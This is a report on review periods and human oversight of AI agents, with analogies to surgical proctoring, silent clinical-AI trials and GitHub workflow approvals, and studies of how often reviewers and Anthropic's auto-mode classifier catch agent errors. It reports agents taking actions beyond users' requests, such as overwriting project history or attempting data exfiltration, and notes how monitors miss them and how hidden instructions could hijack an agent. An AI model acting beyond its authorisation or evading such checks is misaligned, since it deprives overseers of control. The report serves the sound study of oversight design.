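*Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) lists two failings in focused review among the ten most common medical-staff findings from 2025 hospital inspections. Inspectors found files with no sign of a review, unfinished reviews, and generic forms that didn't cover the privilege in question. Some hospitals had used their routine monitoring of established clinicians instead, which amounts to skipping the review period. Problems with routine monitoring accounted for three more of the ten findings. Hospitals often tracked the same general figures for every clinician, such as patients' length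 of stay, and had no measures specific to fields such as psychiatry or radiology.

Vargas gives no count for each failing, so the ranking doesn't show what share of hospitals neglect the review. But an organisation with dozens of agent authorities could easily end up with the same half-finished files. It could guard against this by having its software block actions under a new authority until the log lists a reviewer and a condition for ending the review.

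### How many supervised operations are enough

A surgeon new to robotic surgery operates at first under a proctor, a more experienced surgeon who watches and assesses. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports that the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends at least three to five proctored operations before a surgeon works independently, and then 20 to 24 operations a year to stay qualified. Hospitals may ask for more or fewer, and *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* describes their expectations as inconsistent.

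Five operations are a very small sample by the statistics that apply to refunds. A surgeon who causes a serious problem in one operation in five would have no serious problems in five operations about a third of the time. A clean record over five is consistent with a serious-problem rate as high as 45%.

The small number of supervised operations is easier to defend because the hospital already knows something about the surgeon's skill. The usual prerequisites include permission to perform the conventional version of the operation and at least 20 conventional operations in the past year with acceptable results. Guidelines compared in *Robotic surgery governance structures* also call for simulator and laboratory practice before the first supervised patient.

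A proctor also learns more from one operation than an employee learns from one refund. The proctor watches the whole operation and can notice a clumsy movement that happened to do no harm. An employee who only approves or refuses a refund doesn't record how the agent arrived at it. The shop could learn more from each review by having employees mark the steps separately, such as whether the agent opened the right order and applied the right clause of the refund policy. The record would then show when an agent had opened the wrong order and reached the right amount by luck.

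Studies of learning curves suggest that surgeons keep improving long after the proctor has left. A learning curve plots a surgeon's results against the number of operations performed, and researchers look for the point where the results level off. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* reports an expert consensus that prior experience of keyhole surgery, simulator training and structured proctoring can shorten the curve from more than 150 operations to as few as 12 to 15 for selected procedures. *Recommendations for a standardised educational program in robot assisted gynaecological surgery* cites studies that put the number of operations needed for proficiency between 10 and 100.

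If the longest figure is right, a surgeon whose proctor leaves after five operations has at least 145 more to do before the learning curve flattens. At 24 operations a year, that would take six years. Even if the curve is only 12 operations long, the proctor sees less than half of it.

Five may still be enough, because the curve flattens when a surgeon stops improving, and the surgeon may have been safe long before then. To find out, somebody would have to compare patients' outcomes after short and long review periods. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery* (2024) acknowledges that many hospitals treat the number of proctored cases as a substitute for proficiency, and that no data link credentialing to surgeons' performance or patients' outcomes. Any number that an organisation borrows from surgery is therefore a convention.

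*Short-term clinical outcomes of a European training programme for robotic colorectal surgery* describes a programme in which proctors decide how many supervised operations each surgeon needs, rather than requiring a fixed number. The surgeon and the proctor each fill in a score form after every supervised operation, and the proctors base their decision on these forms. Proctors must have done at least 200 robotic bowel resections and submitted a video of their technique for blinded assessment.

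This resembles Wald's sequential test in that a good record ends the review sooner, but an expert's judgement replaces the formula. The method seems reasonable when there are few cases and each gives the reviewer a lot of information. The shop would do better with the formula because it has many cases that each give little information.

### Silent trials of clinical AI

Medical researchers call shadow running a silent trial. The clinicians who treat the patients don't see the model's predictions.

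*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives an unusually clear account of a silent trial that went badly. The model being tested reads ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. In the first silent trial, a research team in Toronto recorded the model's predictions from August to December 2020 and later compared them with the surgeons' decisions.

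The table reports three measures. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen obstructed kidney than to a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing would score 0.50. Sensitivity is the share of obstructed kidneys that the model flags, and specificity is the share of unobstructed kidneys that it does not flag.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
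| Held-back part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, after the repair | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. A review that counted only missed obstructions would have given it a perfect score, just as an agent that pays every claim never refuses a valid one. Reviewers also have to count false alarms and invalid claims that were paid.

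The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the original data and differed in which kidney was affected. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the image format. The team had trained the model on JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEG raised the AUROC to 0.85.

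That score came from the same images the team had used to find the fault, so it wasn't an independent test. The second silent trial provided one, with 711 new observations from 202 patients. Similarly, if the shop rewrites the agent's instructions to correct errors found in 250 refunds, it can check the correction on those refunds, but it needs new ones to measure the new error rate.

A simpler check, counting the model's flags, could have exposed the fault early. Based on its original test results, the model should have flagged slightly under half of the kidneys in the first silent trial, so the chance of ten flags in a row, from ten different patients, was about 1 in 2,000. Anyone counting would have become suspicious within a few weeks, well before it was known which children would need surgery.

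Kwong and colleagues also checked whether the repaired model worked badly for any group of patients. They found a sensitivity above 90% in every group that included obstructed kidneys, and 100% for girls. But the second trial contained only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls, and six successes out of six are consistent with a miss rate as high as 39%.

Silent trials can catch other faults in the link between a model and its surroundings. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a framework for running models inside hospital record systems, mentions broken data connections and badly chosen test patients. For example, researchers might test a model meant for use at admission only on patients who went on to stay three days, although nobody knows at admission which patients those will be.

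Little experience has been published so far. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 and included 18 studies of clinical AI after its development. Silent evaluations were one of five groups of studies. The paper calls the field emerging and the silent phase conceptually unsettled. Its search didn't systematically cover hospitals' internal reports or suppliers' documents, so there may be many more unpublished silent trials.

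Their review also describes failures that a silent trial would miss because they appear only once clinicians see the output and act on it. Examples include extra work for staff and signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. These failures are a reason to follow a silent trial with pre-release review before allowing independent action.

### First-time contributors to software projects

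GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, can run automatic jobs called workflows. When an outsider proposes a change to a public project, a workflow may build and test the changed program, so the outsider's code runs on GitHub's computers before anyone accepts it. GitHub (2021) found that people were exploiting this to mine cryptocurrency. It introduced a form of pre-release review that requires someone with write access to the project to approve a first-time contributor's workflows before they run.

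Each approval covers only the version the person inspected, so a changed version needs a new approval. GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* tells reviewers to be especially alert to changes in the files that define the workflows. GitHub deletes any run that has waited more than 30 days, so an unanswered request is never approved by default.

The rule stops a stranger who opens an account and immediately submits mining code. It doesn't stop a stranger with a little patience, as GitHub itself warns:

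1. The contributor corrects a spelling mistake in the project's documentation.
2. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, sees that the correction is harmless and accepts it.
3. The contributor no longer counts as a first-timer, so the workflows in the next proposal run without approval, and that proposal contains the attack.

One accepted change would be weak evidence even from an honest contributor. It is also the wrong kind of evidence here, because the maintainer judged a spelling correction but the contributor gained permission to run code. The shop would make the same mistake if it let its agent issue refunds because customers liked the tone of the agent's emails.

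The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, calls the first-time rule a security risk and recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. GitHub offers that setting, but by default it still requires approval only for people new to the project. The stricter setting is standing pre-approval, which takes up more of maintainers' time on a busy project. GitHub chose its original rule as a compromise between safety and convenience after talking to several maintainers, and didn't present it as the result of a trial.

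Under either setting, some workflows still run without review because they start from the project's own trusted code. An organisation reviewing an agent should likewise check whether the agent can reach the same result through another tool that nobody is watching.

A contributor's good record also doesn't protect a project if someone steals the contributor's account. GitHub (2026) describes attackers who used stolen credentials to add workflows that stole more credentials. In public projects, GitHub now holds workflow runs it identifies as potentially malicious until a collaborator approves them through an authenticated web session. This check looks for signs of an attack, so it can catch a malicious run even from the account of someone who has contributed for ten years. An attacker could similarly take over a promoted agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a customer's message, and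 a review of the agent's first uses would not prevent that.

### Rules that log before they block

Security engineers often test a new rule without enforcing it. For example, a website can send browsers a list of sources its pages may load scripts from. In report-only mode, the browser still loads a script from any other source but reports it to the site's owner. SELinux, which controls what programs on a Linux computer may do, has a similar "permissive" mode that logs forbidden actions but allows them.

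A log-only mode lets the actions take effect, unlike shadow running, because it tests the rule rather than the agent. Its main use is to find legitimate work that the rule would block.

Suppose the shop wants its payment software to refuse a second refund on the same order. It first runs the rule in log-only mode for two weeks, and the rule flags twelve requests. An employee finds that nine came from honest customers whose orders had arrived in two damaged parcels. The shop can now change the rule to allow for split deliveries before it starts refusing refunds.

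Log-only mode can also reveal several problems in one run. Enforcement will often stop a program at its first forbidden action, but in log-only mode the program continues and may show that it needs other permissions the rule's author forgot.

The rule gives no protection while it only logs. A short trial can also miss legitimate work that happens only once a year, such as a stocktake. Two weeks without protection is a small risk for a limit on $45 refunds. For a rule that prevents an agent from deleting customer records, it would be better to enforce the rule from the start and accept that it will block some work.

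### What does not carry over to agents

Silent trials and log-only modes need little adaptation, because both already test software. The comparison with surgeons is much weaker.

The Joint Commission requires the review even though surgeons already have reasons to be careful when no proctor is in the room. A surgeon who harms patients can lose a licence, a job and a reputation, while an agent has nothing comparable to lose. Surgeons also usually improve with practice, so their first five operations somewhat understate how well they will perform later, but an agent doesn't improve with use if its model and instructions stay fixed.

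A supplier can replace an agent's model overnight, while a surgeon doesn't change that abruptly. So GitHub's practice of approving one exact version suits an agent better than a privilege that a person keeps for years.

A hospital must review each surgeon separately, whereas a company can review one agent and run the same version in 500 shops, so the review takes very little effort per use. But all 500 copies will make the same mistake, possibly at the same time, while surgeons tend to make different ones.

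The difference in speed is even larger. A surgeon who does 24 operations a year takes about eleven weeks to complete five, so colleagues have time to discuss each one. An agent that acts 5,000 times a day reaches its 250th use in just over an hour. Unless the organisation limits the agent to the reviewers' pace, it will have acted thousands of times before they finish reading about those 250 uses.

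Speed also changes how much harm can follow a clean review. After five clean operations, the surgeon's true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, which would harm about eleven patients a year. For the agent, that limit is only 1.2% after 250 clean uses, but at 5,000 actions a day, an error rate that high would mean about 22,000 errors a year.

According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), its Copilot coding agent counts as an outside contributor, so a person has to approve workflows on the agent's changes before they run. GitHub acknowledged that waiting for approval delays test results, and in March 2026 it gave project administrators a setting to skip it. An administrator who wanted evidence first could run a review period before changing the setting.

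## Experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

The shop's calculations assume a 70% detection rate. Psychologists have studied for 20 years how often people miss things they are looking for, and since 2025 several groups have measured how many errors people catch when they oversee AI agents. Most of the detection rates for agents are between about 40% and 75%. These rates come from short sessions with many errors, so they may overstate how well a reviewer would do when reading a hundred refunds a day, only one of them bad.

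### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching an image for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues explain in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation* (2015) that people also decide sooner in such searches that nothing is there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target.

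When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which also gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In cancer screening and baggage checks, fewer than one case in a hundred contains a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention.

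This means that during a review period, the reviewer probably gets worse at catching errors as the agent improves. Suppose the shop's agent goes from 10% wrong refunds to 1%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 70% to 50% as errors become scarce. In 1,000 refunds, the reviewer used to record 70 of 100 errors and now records 5 of 10. A manager reading the log would conclude that errors had fallen by a factor of 14, when they had fallen by a factor of 10. A sudden fault is also harder to catch after a long run of correct refunds, because the reviewer expects the next one to be right.

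Checking a refund is quite different from searching a picture, because the employee must open the order record and compare two dates rather than rely on noticing an error by eye. But after 99 records have matched, the employee may stop opening them, and would then miss an error just as someone searching a picture might.

### Wrong advice from a machine

The agent's proposal also influences the person who checks it, and several experiments have measured this automation bias.

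*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
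|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the early days of a review period, when an employee may see 50 good refunds before a bad one. Every radiologist saw ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they added to the radiologists' trust. The researchers also invented the suggestions, and doctors may respond differently to a product they know.

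Wrong advice from an AI can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnosis study in which the accuracy of 223 health professionals fell below baseline when the AI was wrong. It also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed automation bias when a language model gave them wrong answers.

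Evidence from ordinary practice is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers trained software to distinguish those specialists' notes from those of colleagues who hadn't received an assessment. It did little better than chance, so the specialists apparently weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment, which is what a shop's reviewer needs to do.

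### Approving plans and actions before they take effect

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of pre-release review with 248 people. An agent built on GPT-3.5 wrote a plan for an everyday task, such as paying a credit card bill, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

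Three of the six plans had flaws, but participants who could not edit plans said they distrusted the flawed ones only 3% to 21% of the time. One plan put two currency trades into a single step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing raised the success rate on that task from zero to between 10% and 13%. But participants also rewrote plans that were already right, which cut the success rate on a simple alarm-setting task from about 92% to 78%.

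Approving each action clearly helped on one of the six tasks, a trip to Japan for which the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose from about 5% to 23%. Participants could have caught the mismatch by rereading the request, but most still ended up with the wrong trip.

He and colleagues paid participants who did both kinds of review for ten minutes beyond the planned 30. These participants also reported more mental effort, and across all six tasks they did not do reliably better than the agent alone. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current agent would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see.

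Reviewers' success also depends on what the approval screen shows. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor the harmless-sounding report.csv, which it had filled with raw invoice rows several steps earlier. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

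| What the screen contained | Unsafe requests refused | Good requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, rearranged around a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 s |

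Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which roughly doubled the time they took. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the 95% interval for its advantage over the log runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory.

Their counts also show how misleading an agreement rate can be. The agent was right half the time, but people approved 73% of its requests when they saw the short description and 55% when they saw the consequence statement. A company that improved its approval screen halfway through a review period would see agreement drop and might blame the agent.

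Wrongly refused requests matter more as an agent gets better. If the shop's reviewers behaved like the volunteers with the consequence statement, they would stop about eight bad refunds and 140 good ones in 1,000 refunds with ten errors. Real reviewers would surely refuse far fewer, because they would not expect half the requests to be unsafe. For the same reason, they would catch fewer of the bad ones, so the shop shouldn't use the 76% catch rate in its own calculations.

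Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people with no software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's requests, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 60% of these, taking about eight seconds per decision.

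Other participants had help from a language model, which allowed eight routine actions and referred ten others to them, including all seven excessive ones. Participants blocked only 54% of the excessive actions. The help saved them 22 seconds out of 142 over the day.

Another group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only 40% of the excessive actions. These participants mostly chose "ask" as their rule, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The cause isn't clear, and the comparison is weaker because Yan recruited extra people into this group after random assignment had ended.

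Some of these approvals were probably differences of opinion rather than lapses. Of the people who approved every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind, but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was away. Refunds have borderline cases too, so the shop should decide before the review starts whether a kind refund that breaks the written policy counts as an error.

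### Reading the work afterwards

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people who return to a finished task and read the agent's trace (its record of steps, reasons and screenshots). They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In one study, researchers summarised the agent's trace in three ways. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written account that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Reviewing a wrong answer took them about nine minutes with the checklist, seven with the flowchart and five with the written account. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain part of these differences.

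When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This supports the advice to read the order record before the agent's reasons.

The researchers then built a new screen that linked the checklist to the trace, and compared it with the original display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, and people who found an error took 230 seconds instead of 271. But the published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, and that accuracy rose because they wrongly rejected two fewer correct answers. People who missed an error were also more confident with the new screen, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because of the rows of green ticks, which the screen displayed even where the agent had wrongly claimed to meet a requirement.

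In *Looks Fine to Me* by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had caught errors. The 36 participants each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the supplied checks, although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

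Developers also rely on such checks in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports that developers who find an agent's code hard to review may treat test results as a guarantee that it is correct. An employee who trusts the payment system's "success" message makes the same mistake.

The detection rate in the programming study varied widely:

- Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.
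- Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another.
- The rate rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the rise, since nobody went without this feedback.

People also lost their alertness quickly. When a hidden defect came right after a task whose checks had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When there was one correct task in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller.

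Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower review catches more, because the longer time includes repairing the code. Still, review time would be a better warning sign than the reviewer's own confidence. The shop's log already records when each verdict was given, and if a reviewer starts approving refunds in a quarter of the usual time, their work is worth checking.

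### Before or after

No study described here tested people who approve actions in advance and people who read the record afterwards on the same errors. The rates below come from different tasks and people, so they can't show which form of review is better.

| What people reviewed | Study | Share of errors caught | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, before execution | He and colleagues | 3–21% of flawed plans distrusted | Not measured separately |
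| Single actions, before execution | Hossain and colleagues | 45–76%, depending on the screen | 16–39 seconds per action |
| Single actions, before execution | Yan | 60% | About 8 seconds per action |
| The trace of a finished task | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 54% in the final study | About 4 minutes per task |
| Finished code | Dissanayake and colleagues | 39% | 6–11 minutes per task |

Approving each action in a 12-action task takes between six and seven minutes at 33 seconds per action, longer than the four minutes people spent on a finished trace.

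In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), eight people used agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, because by then the agent had spent a long time on the wrong thing. Participants didn't want to check every step either, so the paper calculates where to put checkpoints to minimise the user's total time. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten correctly only about 60% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, any failure means searching all ten steps for the first mistake and redoing everything after it. A check halfway takes a little time in every task but shortens that search.

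The calculation assumes that people recognise wrong results. If they approve one by mistake, the model treats all the earlier steps as correct and never searches them again. With detection rates like those in the table, that would happen often.

Overseeing an agent may change what people notice as well as how much they notice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had people do tasks on manipulative websites, sometimes alone and sometimes overseeing an agent. Hossain and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

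### Remedies for reviewers' lapses

Planting known errors has the best experimental support, though the experiments used pictures rather than agents' actions. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned immediately whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms.

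Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered planted targets throughout the session. People searched for a letter T among Ls, and they missed fewer Ts when the researchers planted extra ones and gave immediate feedback on them. When people had to look for both T and O, they improved mainly on whichever letter was planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that they had learned to look for that letter's features rather than to search more thoroughly in general.

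The shop should therefore plant every kind of error it cares about, because an employee who has practised on late parcels may get no better at judging a photograph of a broken vase. Planting five errors for every hundred real refunds would cost $10 a day. If the agent errs on 1% of refunds, the planted cases raise the share of wrong refunds in the review to nearly 6%. A detection rate measured under those conditions may not hold once the planting stops, so the planting should continue for as long as the review does.

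Rewards might also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewarding people reduced the low-prevalence effect. A shop could pay employees a small bonus for each planted error they catch, but it would also need to deduct something for each valid refund they refuse, or they would profit from refusing every doubtful one.

Another remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the agent's answer. None of the agent experiments above tested this, so the evidence for it is indirect. If wrong advice pushes health professionals below their baseline, writing down an answer first may help, because the reviewer can then compare it with the agent's. Shadow running works this way when the person handling the case can't see the agent's decision.

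Deciding before seeing the agent's answer takes longer, because the employee has to do the whole job. If it cost $6 a refund instead of $2, doing it for all 250 refunds would add $1,000. The shop could do it for a random 50 for an extra $200, and use the results to check its ordinary reviews. If employees who decide first disagree with the agent on 4% of refunds, and those who see its answer disagree on only 2%, the ordinary reviewers may be missing half the errors. Fifty refunds are too few to show such a gap reliably, so the shop would have to continue the comparison for several months.

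If two reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, together they catch 91%. The two searchers whom Wolfe and colleagues tested were working together, so their failure doesn't rule out a benefit from separate reviews. But the benefit is smaller when some errors are hard for everyone. People fixed 8% of the hidden defects in one programming task and 75% in another, an average of about 42%. If all the defects were equally hard, a second person working separately should raise that average to 66%. Since they aren't, the pair would catch 15% in the first task and 94% in the second, or about 55% overall.

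Adding a second reviewer doubles the cost and may help less than choosing a better one. Two of the beginners in that study, who each caught 17% of defects, would together catch no more than 31% if their misses were independent, while one advanced programmer caught 57%. These groups had only six and seven people, but a shop choosing reviewers should probably value knowledge of its refund policy over familiarity with AI.

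These studies mostly did not test summaries written by another model. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared their annotations by hand. Hossain and colleagues assumed that the consequence statements they gave volunteers were correct, and separately tested the software meant to produce them. The software detected 89% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the summary will have difficulty noticing the other 11%, because the summary will not warn of them.

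That software used recorded events and never the agent's own account of its work, a sensible precaution for any summary. It may be more useful for blocking actions than for giving advice. When the researchers let it block actions, the share of attacks in which one agent caused real harm fell from 43% to 5%, with a small loss of legitimate work. Where software can trace a violation, the organisation can stop it automatically and leave reviewers the cases that need judgement.

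### A review period of fixed length

None of these experiments reproduces a review period of fixed length. In the agent studies that measured a detection rate, each participant judged at most 18 cases, and at least a third of the cases contained an error. The radiologists judged 50 mammograms, and about a quarter came with a wrong suggestion. Nobody followed reviewers through 100 or 250 real uses of one agent with an error rate near 1%, and no study used the reviewers' verdicts to decide whether the agent would go on to act alone.

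That last difference could make reviewers less careful or more careful. An employee who knows that 30 more approvals will end the review has a reason to approve without checking, but may also read more carefully, knowing that nobody will check the agent afterwards.

An experiment of this kind would be feasible but not cheap, because errors are rare and measuring how often reviewers catch them takes many cases. If 40 employees each reviewed 250 refunds with an error rate of 1%, the 10,000 cases would include about 100 errors, enough to estimate the detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. At $2 a review, this would cost $20,000. Comparing two kinds of approval screen would cost at least twice as much.

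## What records of deployed agents show

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies have records of people approving agents' actions during ordinary work, across millions of interactions. These records can seldom be used to identify mistaken approvals, because they don't include the correct decision for each case.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. At the start of 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users could switch on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking.

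Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

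Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more errors. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. And people who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the agent enough to keep using it, so auto-approval may have risen partly because less satisfied users left.

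Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few users are likely to watch every step of a turn that long.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built. It estimates that 73% had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is least practical.

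A Claude model made these classifications and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for involvement as upper limits. The human in the loop may also have only sent the agent a message. The 0.8% is less reassuring for an agent that makes many calls, since it means one irreversible action in every 125.

### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. The figure may have risen because the agent improved, users became less careful, or the company counted differently.

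Agreement rates like these don't measure how carefully people checked. Users object more often to other proposals, and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents to them. But a user can reject a sound plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure how well people check permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

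These rates are far below the 45% to 76% that people achieved when approving single actions in the laboratory. Participants there judged a short series of requests, many of them bad. Anthropic's testers were busy with other work and met one bad command among many good ones, which is closer to a real deployment. But they were not working on their own code, and developers might protect their own files more carefully. Anthropic was also testing a replacement for these prompts that it wanted to make the default.

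A detection rate this low makes a clean record much weaker evidence. If the shop's reviewer caught 13.6% of errors, 250 refunds without a detected error would put the upper limit on the agent's error rate at about 9%, compared with 1.2% for a perfect reviewer. At 5% detection, the limit would be 24%. Showing an error rate under 1% would take about 2,200 clean reviews at 13.6% detection. An employee whose main job is checking refunds should do much better than the testers, but the shop shouldn't count approvals that someone clicks while doing something else.

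### Automated approval

Anthropic's replacement is auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. The software lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them:

1. A quick first pass answers yes or no and leans towards blocking.
2. If the first pass flags the action, a slower second pass reasons about whether the user authorised it.
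3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow an action.

| Test of the classifier | Cases | Result |
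|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% missed |

The first three results come from the earlier of the two accounts, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The second test included only 52 real cases, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user's request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. The classifier also sometimes relied on an earlier approval of a similar action, and Anthropic comments that "one approval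 isn't a pattern".

In the tester study, distracted people and the classifier reviewed plainly dangerous commands. Both blocked 137 of them. The classifier blocked another 800 that the humans had approved, and the humans blocked six that the classifier had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% with the classifier alone to only 89.6%.

Refund errors are less obvious, and a classifier can recognise them only if it has the order record and the shop's policy. The shop could use such a classifier to block forbidden actions, but it would still need people, or another source of correct answers, to measure how often permitted refunds are wrong.

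Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It acknowledged in an earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who was already checking every action carefully.

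### Trust that grows through habit

Many users had already given the agent more authority on their own. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed.

These users have in effect given the agent more authority without the evidence that audit-first rollout requires. Someone who bypasses the prompts after 200 apparently trouble-free sessions doesn't know how many of the agent's actions were right.

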